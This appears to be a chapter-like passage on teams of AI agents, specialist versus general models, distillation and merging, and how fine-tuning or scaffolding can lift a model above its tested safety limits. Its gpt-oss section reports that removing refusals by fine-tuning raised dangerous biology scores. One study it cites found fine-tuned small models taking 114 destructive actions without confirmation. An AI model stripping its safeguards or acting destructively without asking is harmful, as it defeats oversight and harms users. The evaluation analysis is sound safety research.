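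### Fermat's Last Theorem

The most impressive documented work by a team of copies is a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Checking a proof by computer requires rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in which every step is explicit. Mathematicians expected this to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem.

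In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens in all, and that the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to prove next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the proof has no gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

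Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform he had built with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent can split a hard statement into easier ones, and any other agent can see which of these are still unproved. Each proof is stored in its own file, so agents don't overwrite each other's work.

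Proofs suit teamwork unusually well because Lean checks every piece. An agent can use another agent's theorem without trusting that agent or knowing how the proof works, which removes most of the difficulty the groups of four had with each other's facts.

The case shows that a team of copies can do this, but nobody ran a single agent on the same task with the same six billion tokens, so we don't know how much of the success was due to having a team. One copy could not have done it in the same time, because six billion tokens in 11 days is about 6,300 per second. At 100 tokens per second, one copy would need almost two years. It might have finished in that time, but it would have needed something like Prove2Me to keep track of its work, because six billion tokens would fill a context of one million tokens 6,000 times.

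Teams of Claude agents failed without the platform and succeeded with it, which is fairly good evidence that organisation made the difference. It isn't conclusive, because the agents in the later attempt could also draw on the earlier attempts, which contributed about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents running an early version of that model proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One agent led the other 999, and they coordinated by claiming tasks and leaving notes in an ordinary database. They used a third as many tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

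The size of the team does not explain all of this. The agents ran on a newer model, and they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. The team also grew from dozens of agents to 1,000 but wrote only about three times as many tokens per second, so many agents were probably waiting for a computer to check a proof or for something useful to do.

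Kevin Buzzard, who leads a long-running human effort to formalise the same theorem, was impressed by the feat. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, since the proof was already known. As with the Towers of Hanoi, the team carried out a plan that people had found, though working out the details took far more skill here.

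Other large projects also lack a baseline. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that the compiler written by his 16 agents can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, but he does not report what one agent would have produced for the same $20,000. Understanding AI describes OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem within days. This too shows what a very large team can do without showing how much the teamwork added.

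### How far the copies specialise

In most of these experiments, the copies did different tasks but did not become specialists. The agents that searched for security flaws were a partial exception, since they built their own tools and concentrated on particular types of flaw. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, also describes specialisation in today's teams as often superficial, because it consists of giving a general model a different prompt or letting general agents divide the jobs among themselves. The report often attributes gains in efficiency to parallel work instead, and leaves open how far a team of identical models can go beyond that.

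Genewein and colleagues also explain how deeper specialisation could lead to lasting growth. A group that divides its labour well needs fewer resources for the same work. It can use the savings to support more members, and a larger group can specialise more narrowly, which saves still more. Their human example is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow or hunt his own food.

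Whether such growth continues depends on how quickly the savings shrink. If every round of specialisation let the same hardware do 25% more work, ten rounds would multiply its output by more than nine. If each round's gain were only half the previous one, total output would never exceed 1.6 times the original. Larger groups also need more coordination, which this calculation ignores. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether this process will play a major or minor part in AI's development.

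Prompted copies seem to have less to gain from specialising than people do. People save a lot of time by specialising because learning a trade takes years and nobody has time to learn them all. A prompted copy already has everything the general model learned, and its role doesn't change the compute needed to write each token. It can still save tokens by working with a shorter context or by producing something that other copies can reuse.

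In a small example from Anthropic's research system, the engineers gave one agent the job of testing a tool with a faulty description. It tried the tool dozens of times and rewrote the description, and agents that used the new version finished their tasks in 40% less time. The 47 lemmas in the second Fermat run similarly spared the new team work that the first had already done. Genewein and colleagues count reusable products like these as a separate route to improvement, because any general agent can use them without specialising. The division of labour itself would probably free up much computing power only if some of the jobs went to smaller networks that could do them equally well.

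## Specialists against generalists, and how developers combine them

Giving a task to a smaller or narrower network makes sense only if that network does the task well enough. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of finished models and from developers' accounts of their own training. Several things usually differ at once in such comparisons, so they show which model performed better more reliably than they show why.

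### A programming specialist and the general model that followed it

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist model, o1-ioi, with an earlier general model, o1, and a later one, o3. OpenAI built o1-ioi by fine-tuning o1, its first reasoning model, for a single contest, the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which sets six hard programming problems. The o3 model had no hand-made strategy for the olympiad.

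To make o1-ioi, the researchers continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and taught it the contest's submission format. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, along with code that generated test inputs. A procedure designed by the researchers then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on 256 of these inputs, ranked the groups with a formula tuned on earlier olympiads, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest parts. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem.

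| System | Rating on CodeForces, a contest website | IOI 2024 points, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The specialist, o1-ioi, scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in about the middle of the human field. Fifty programs picked at random from its output would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It had written the programs it needed for a gold medal, but the selection procedure couldn't pick them out within 50 submissions.

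o3 passed the gold threshold within the 50-submission limit. It made 1,024 attempts at each problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 also did some of its own checking. On problems where a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its output with that of the fast one. OpenAI says that this habit emerged from reinforcement learning and that nobody designed it.

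Specialising o1 raised its CodeForces rating by 541 points, but only 134 of those came from the extra training and the rest came from the selection procedure. The next general model was rated 510 points above the specialist, a lead that corresponds to winning about 95% of the time.

The study shows that a better general model can outperform a specialist built on an older one, but it is weaker evidence against specialising than it looks. o3 was trained with much more reinforcement learning than o1, and OpenAI tested it on the olympiad problems after the competition. OpenAI reports no version of o3 specialised for the olympiad, so the study can't show what specialising would have added to the stronger model.

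Hand-made strategies still work for people who start from weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) also generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. This brought the open model gpt-oss-120b to a gold medal score at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) specialises the model as well, using collected problems, generated reasoning examples, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of answers.

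### Medicine

In medicine, developers usually took an open general model and continued training it on medical papers and guidelines, and they typically reported that this helped. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing seven medical language models with the exact model each was built from.

Their main precaution was to give every model its own best prompt. For each model on each test, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples, and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. A prompt that suits the medical variant may not suit its starting model, so using the same prompt for both can make the variant appear to have gained more than it did. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly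 worse in 38.2%. The other 49.8% were ties.

An extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), added tests based on real clinical notes, which don't read much like research papers. The medical models won 26.7% of comparisons on these tests and lost 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test, the medical models had a small lead on questions about medical knowledge, 1.6% on average, but no significant lead on clinical notes.

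This is probably because the general models had already been trained on much of the same medical text. Training them on it again added little new information and may have harmed their other abilities.

All these models were built on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or others of that generation, and the tests used only questions with fixed answers. The results are therefore good evidence about one training method, but much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on medical cases or training on hospital records that no general model has seen.

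### Where small specialists still win

Chess remains the clearest win for a specialist, since the small Leela network outplayed every general model in the tests described earlier. A more ordinary example is choosing software tools. An agent may have access to thousands of tools, such as flight booking or hotel search, and their descriptions don't all fit in its context.

Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights to choose tools. The model splits a request into steps, a keyword search lists up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, a general model with 402 billion weights, and then used reinforcement learning. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly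 the right set of tools.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-4-Maverick, best prompting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (same tools as in training) | 20.5 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| ToolBench G2 (mostly new tools) | 11.2 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Gorilla | 8.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| CRAFT | 53.4 | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench | 55.3 | 72.8 | 80.6 |

Even the smallest trained model scored 37.6% on the first test, seven points above Maverick. The prompting gave Maverick a fair chance, because the researchers tried four ways of organising its work, all with worked examples. But Maverick dates from April 2025, 18 months before the study came out. In the workflow the small models used, it scored only 10.1%, half the score of the untrained Qwen3-8B. A current general model might well do better than either.

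This is one of the few direct comparisons between variants and a model that helped to make them, in this case Maverick. The variants could beat Maverick because they learned from more than its own knowledge. The dataset came with the correct tools for each request, and Maverick was given these when it planned the training examples, but at test time it had to find the tools unaided.

Part of the lead may come from learning the dataset's conventions, such as how many tools a request is supposed to need. Choosing one extra tool counts as a failure, even if the tool is sensible. Conventions don't explain all of the lead, because there were also gains on Gorilla and CRAFT, whose tools come from different collections. On TaskBench, which requires planning in unfamiliar subjects, Maverick won by about eight points. Zhou and colleagues think planning there takes some knowledge of the subject, which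 would favour a larger model.

Another comparison looks more impressive but is harder to trust. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 96.0% on simple function calls, against 72.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 72.9% for GPT-5.2. However, the small model used a special prompting method that omits the usual formal tool definitions, and the large models apparently did not. Claude scored 95.5% on the "multiple" category, only two points behind the small model. If it can handle those calls, it can surely handle simple ones, so most of the 23-point gap on simple calls is probably due to format.

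The tasks on which small specialists do well have a narrow output format and plenty of examples, such as the 21,361 training requests in the tool study. A program can easily check each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The tasks also require little outside knowledge, since the board position or tool description contains most of what matters.

### What a specialist loses

A specialist can also get worse at tasks close to its own. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning several small models to use tools. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B recognised 81.2% of the cases where none of its tools suited the request. Afterwards, it recognised 35.4% and tended to call a tool in the rest.

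On a set of shopping tasks, the four starting models took a total of 12 destructive actions without asking for confirmation, while their fine-tuned variants took 114. Some of the increase is expected because at least one of the starting models hardly used tools. But it is still a drawback, and it could easily go unnoticed if the models were scored only on completed tasks.

Training a model on new tasks can make it lose old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. How much it loses depends heavily on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained variants of a model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and then tested them on unrelated tasks. Among variants that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their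 old abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal.

The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far a variant's answers to the *new* task had moved from the starting model's. The researchers measured this as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

averaged over the new task's prompts. Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the variant's. The measure is zero if the two models answer identically. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small network built to test the idea.

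The small network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose the image shows a 4 and the network already tends to answer "4". Reinforcement learning rewards that answer, so the network changes little. Supervised training might instead use the label "0" for every even digit, which is just as correct but requires the network to change a lot. The researchers also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least change. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so a model forgets less when it stays close to its starting state, whichever training method is used.

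This closeness probably also explains why reinforcement learning so often brings out abilities the model already has instead of adding new ones. Learning a task that the starting model always fails requires a bigger change, which puts more of the old abilities at risk.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, but many tasks come only with examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model on such examples while keeping it close to the starting model. The method uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question with an expert's answer and prompted to respond in its own way. The student writes a response from the question alone, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's.

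This works if the model can make good use of an example in its prompt. In a test, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool call 42% of the time unaided and 100% of the time with the matching example in its prompt. When it acted as the teacher, its answers were also about half as far from its normal behaviour as those of a variant trained directly on the examples, by a measure similar to the one in *RL's Razor*.

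Self-distillation has shown more promising results in medical specialisation. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on clinical questions that came with answers but no written reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning by nearly a third, because the model learned to imitate brief answers. Self-distillation instead raised its accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning. These results compare the variant with its starting model, so they don't show how it would perform against a large general model.

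Self-distillation also taught a model new facts from articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it could not have read during its original training.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Questions that rely on the facts indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

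The poor result in the first row is relevant to the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested, because several of them gained their extra knowledge mainly through further training on text. The last row shows that a copy given the right article in its prompt still did slightly better than any variant, although a real system would first have to find that article.

On skills such as tool use, the variants still outperformed their starting models with up to 128 tries per question. By that test, training added abilities. This is consistent with the argument from information, because the expert answers supplied something the model lacked.

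Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. With a model of three billion weights, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, apparently because a model that small learns too little from an example in its prompt. It was four points better at seven billion weights and seven points better at 14 billion. It also had trouble turning a model that answers at once into one that reasons at length, since that is a large change in behaviour, and it did not completely prevent forgetting.

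### How developers fold specialists back into one model

One way to avoid forgetting is to keep specialists separate and route each task to the right one, as Self-MoE did with its adapters. But a single request may need several skills, and many developers would rather have one model with all of them. When a model trains on every subject at once, progress in one sometimes undoes progress in another, which developers call the see-saw effect. Several developers therefore train specialists separately and then combine them into one model.

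*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a straightforward way to combine specialists. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made six copies of one base model and trained each with a large amount of reinforcement learning in one area: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent work, agentic coding or agentic search. The specialists then wrote training examples, and the final model learned from these. DeepSeek says that models trained on the examples performed only marginally below the specialists, and that more reinforcement learning on all areas together effectively closed the gap. It gives no figures for either claim.

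*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for the next generation, the company replaced that last mixed stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, so it never trains on recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, sets out the whole process. The developers first fine-tune a general model on a broad mixture of examples. They then train copies of it separately in areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. In the final stage the general model becomes the student, and each of its answers goes to the specialist for that kind of task. For a token $y_t$, the student receives the score

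$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

where both probabilities are for that token after the same preceding text. Suppose the student wrote a word to which it had given a probability of 50%. If the mathematics specialist would have given it 90%, the score is about 0.6 and the word becomes more likely. If the specialist would have given it 5%, the score is about −2.3 and the word becomes less likely. A long solution yields thousands of such scores, whereas simple reinforcement learning yields a single verdict on the whole answer. The teacher is also cheap to run, because it only has to read the solution.

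| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

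Xiaomi overstates the result when it writes that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains. The student closed less than a third of the gap to the specialist on BrowseComp, and its creative writing got worse. It did match its teachers in mathematics and programming, where its small leads over them may be due to chance or to the ordinary rewards for correct answers that Xiaomi mixed into this stage. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 uses such rewards so that no single teacher limits the student.

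### Did the specialists help?

A model trained without specialists might have done just as well. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test of this. The researchers trained specialists in mathematics, following instructions and repairing software, all from one model with 30 billion weights, then measured how much of the specialists' improvement each method reproduced in a single model.

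| Method | Share of the specialists' gains in one model |
|---|---|
| Average the specialists' weights | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on one area after another, no specialists | 78% |
| Fine-tune on answers the specialists wrote | 82% |
| Add up the specialists' changes to the weights | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning on all areas together, no specialists | 88% |
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 94% |

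Mixed training without specialists beat every method that used them except on-policy distillation, which led it by no more than six percentage points. The two methods were never more than three points apart on any of the five tests, and mixed training was ahead on two. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers might also have done better if it had been followed by more reinforcement learning, as it was at DeepSeek.

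The study shows a larger advantage in speed. The distilled model matched the specialists at following instructions after about 25,000 training samples and at repairing software after about 30,000, while mixed training needed at least 150,000 in each area. But these counts appear to leave out the training of the specialists themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that the whole process requires less training.

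Part of the appeal of specialists is organisational, because separate teams can train them at the same time with settings that suit each area, and a failed run in one area doesn't spoil the others. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on one area after another, it lost some of the mathematics it had learned in the second stage while learning to repair software in the third.

Other developers reported similar methods. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into a model with 250 billion weights. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using seven specialists, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using five. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining two, one for reasoning and agent work and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. A student can still forget skills that no specialist teaches. According to *Branch and Consolidate*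 (2026), the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra dealt with this by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for those skills.

### Merging weights directly

Merging combines specialists without further training. It works only for models with the same architecture, and usually for ones that share a starting model. If the starting model has weights $\theta_0$ and specialist $i$ has weights $\theta_i$, the merged model has

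$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i-\theta_0)$$

where $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly to apply each specialist's changes. Plain averaging of three specialists makes every $\alpha_i$ one third. In Ma and colleagues' test, averaging also kept about a third of the gains, which is what one would expect if a change applied at a third of its strength has roughly a third of its effect. Their other recipe kept 86% overall, but only 73% in mathematics.

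Good values for the $\alpha_i$ are hard to find because the changes can interfere with each other. Some developers therefore use merging only to give distillation a better starting point. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that this improves the final model and avoids an extra round of training on mixed data. It also reports that the merged model's initial scores don't reliably predict how well it will learn.

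Specialists also seem to benefit from general training. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists in understanding images, each the best in its own area but behind in the others. The two strongest overall, which specialised in reading documents and operating computer screens, had general training in several areas first, while the other three had trained only in their own area.

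### How long a specialist's lead lasts

Several specialists have lost their lead to the next general model, as o1-ioi did to o3. Jeong and colleagues note in their extended study that the general Llama-3-8B outscored Meditron-70B on a public leaderboard of medical questions. Meditron, a medical variant of the previous Llama generation, had nearly nine times as many weights.

DeepSeek's models show something similar. Alongside V3.2, the company made V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained only on reasoning and with a smaller penalty for long answers. It reached gold medal level in the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads. DeepSeek rated the ordinary V3.2 as comparable to GPT-5, and Speciale as better than GPT-5 and level with Gemini 3.0 Pro. DeepSeek-V4 instead includes very long reasoning as one of three modes of the general model. To build it, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different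 amounts of reasoning and distilled them into one model.

Developers who use distillation plan for this kind of catching up, because it transfers the specialist's abilities directly into the next general model. Xiaomi describes a cycle in which the improved student becomes the starting point for stronger specialists, which then teach the next student. Ma and colleagues also report benefits from repeating the process. New abilities would still have to come mainly from the specialists' own training, with its verifiers and practice problems, because distillation mostly passes on what the specialists have learned. The general model that benefits is a successor with new weights, so a model whose weights stay fixed can gain from a specialist only by calling on it.

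Low running costs should keep some small specialists in use for longer, but not all of them. Chatbots often use a separate small model for side jobs such as deciding whether to search the web or giving a conversation a title. DeepSeek-V4 does these jobs itself when it receives a special token. It has already processed the conversation, which a separate model would have to process again. Using the large general model therefore saves time, and developers don't have to maintain a second model.

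A specialist is most likely to keep its lead when the next general model can't easily absorb its abilities. A chess network that searches through positions works quite differently from a language model, and having the language model call it is simpler than training the language model to match it. A specialist trained on a company's private records should also keep its advantage for as long as the developers of general models can't get those records. A specialist trained on public data with a public test has much less protection, because the developer of the next general model can use the same data and test.

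## What specialised variants mean for tests and rules that treat a model's limits as fixed

Before releasing a new general model, developers usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. Each test gives a score for one model, in one set-up, on one date. Developers who rely on that score to decide whether to release the model are assuming that nobody will later get much better results from the same model.

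Let $s(M,e)$ be the score of model $M$ in set-up $e$, where the set-up includes the prompt, the tools, the number of copies and any further training. A test measures $s(M,e_0)$ for the set-up $e_0$ that the testers chose. The number that matters for safety is

$$\max_{e\in E}\ s(M,e)$$

where $E$ contains every set-up that people with access to the model could afford to build while it remains in use. The test score can't be higher than this maximum, but it can be a lot lower. It is a safe upper limit only if the testers already found the best set-up or added a large enough margin.

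How far the score can fall short depends on who has the weights.

| Way to get more from a tested model | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, tools and supporting software | Anyone | Anyone with an account |
| Teams of copies | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone who can pay for the tokens |
| Fine-tuned variants | Anyone with training hardware | Only through the developer |
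| Using the model to train other models | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone who can pay and has an open model to train |

The assumption that a model's limits are fixed is most reasonable for a closed model whose users can't fine-tune it and have little computing power. The developer can also retest such a model when better tools appear, and withdraw it if necessary. Closed weights don't prevent an agent from training somebody else's open model, as the agents in PostTrainBench do, but most of those variants were much weaker than the agents that trained them. The assumption is weakest for open weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, and inside the developer's own company, where staff and agents may have the weights, the training code and thousands of chips.

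### How much cheap improvements can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of these later gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Because improvements on different tests are hard to compare, they converted each one into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores 40%, and access to a search engine raises its score to 55%. If a model of the same kind would need compute $C'$ to score 55% without the search engine, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

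Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from published papers. Often they could calculate only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

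| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of original training | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | same |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
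| An agent that gives tasks to copies of itself | over 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | same |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | same |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the improvements it studied raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. It cites an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, so fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost $50,000. Far more people can afford that than can afford to train a new GPT-4.

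These gains are narrower than they look. A model with a calculator may match one trained with 20 times the compute at arithmetic and be no better at anything else. The measure also doesn't distinguish between bringing out an ability the model already has and adding a new one. Using a verifier to pick the best of 100 answers counts as a large gain, although the model could already write the right answer. Failed techniques are less likely to be published, so a survey of published ones probably overstates the typical gain.

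The figures don't carry over directly to current models either. Reasoning models already write out their steps without a special prompt, and many assistants come with tools, so their starting scores already include part of the gain. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues were unsure how the gains change as models grow, or how large the total gain is when several improvements are combined. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the rows of the table to estimate a combined gain.

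One suggestion is a safety buffer, which means introducing protective measures before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a dangerous ability normally appears in models trained with $10^{26}$ operations. If later improvements might be equivalent to 5 times as much training, the measures should start at $2\times10^{25}$ operations, and if they might be equivalent to 20 times as much, at $5\times10^{24}$. Any error in estimating future improvements therefore changes the starting point by the same factor.

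### OpenAI's attempt to find a worst case

A tester can also try to build the dangerous variant before anyone else does. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a malicious user could fine-tune the model, so a rigorous risk assessment should cover the changes such a user could feasibly make.

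In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a budget of over a million dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. For comparison, they tested three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

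The fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss improved substantially in biology. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by one point on the other. On outside biology tests, it was about level with o3 and a few points ahead of DeepSeek's model. In hacking, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. On one written test, the released model, gpt-oss, scored zero because it refused to answer, while the variant did better than the human experts. The zero measured the model's willingness to answer, which fine-tuning could easily change. Fine-tuning offered no such easy gain in hacking, because gpt-oss never refused those tasks and browsing rarely helped. The model mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing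 its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training, and released it. The comparison with other open models was cautious, since Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models for harm and so probably underestimated their capabilities. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

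### What a failed attempt proves

A failed attempt to raise a score rules out the set-ups that the testers tried and is evidence against similar ones, but it doesn't establish the maximum over all of $E$. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, and that their supporting software was simple. More elaborate software dividing work among several agents might have done better.

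Stopping training early can also mislead evaluators. In the *Manufactoria* experiments, an evaluator who stopped after 400 steps of near-zero success would have reported that the model couldn't learn a task it mastered soon afterwards.

A failure deserves more weight when the testers are better equipped than the people they are worried about. In August 2025, OpenAI had one of the best training systems in the world, so few outsiders could have done better with the same model. But the weights are still available, and outsiders have improved because agents can now do much of the work of training a small model and stronger models can write the training examples.

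OpenAI left out self-improvement, one of the three kinds of risk it tracks. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far from the High level for self-improvement and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. That view was reasonable for gpt-oss, but applying it to newer models would be risky, since fine-tuning has already made GLM-5.3 clearly better at training other models.

### How safety policies allow for later improvements

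For an open model, OpenAI compared the most dangerous variant it could make with its risk thresholds, as well as the version it planned to release. Anthropic has mainly relied on safety margins and repeated assessments. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its early rules included using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities during tests and keeping a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level.

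By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, 1% would cover most of the fine-tuning in their table, but not training on cleaned science text or on a larger model's explanations. If the sixfold buffer refers to training compute, it is smaller than the gains from several individual techniques. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the buffer only had to cover improvements that the testers had not already tried.

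In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these numbers with general requirements, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to say exactly how large a buffer should be. Testers had to match the effort expected from potential attackers and estimate informally how further research would affect the results. Anthropic also called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The six-month limit applies even if the weights never change, so it does not rely on the assumption that an unchanged model's limits are fixed.

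Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. At the higher thresholds, the policy recommends that all developers make a strong case that attackers couldn't cause catastrophic harm even with stolen or modified weights. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow this recommendation if other developers don't. The newer approach can adapt to unforeseen techniques, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed percentage and buffer.

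### Why automated AI research has its own threshold

A model that is harmless by itself may help build a harmful one, so Anthropic has a separate threshold for automating AI research. The company argues that faster research could lead to every other dangerous ability sooner, possibly before anyone has had time to test for it.

A single model can meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company as a whole can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. The doubling must plausibly come largely from automation rather than more staff or compute, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

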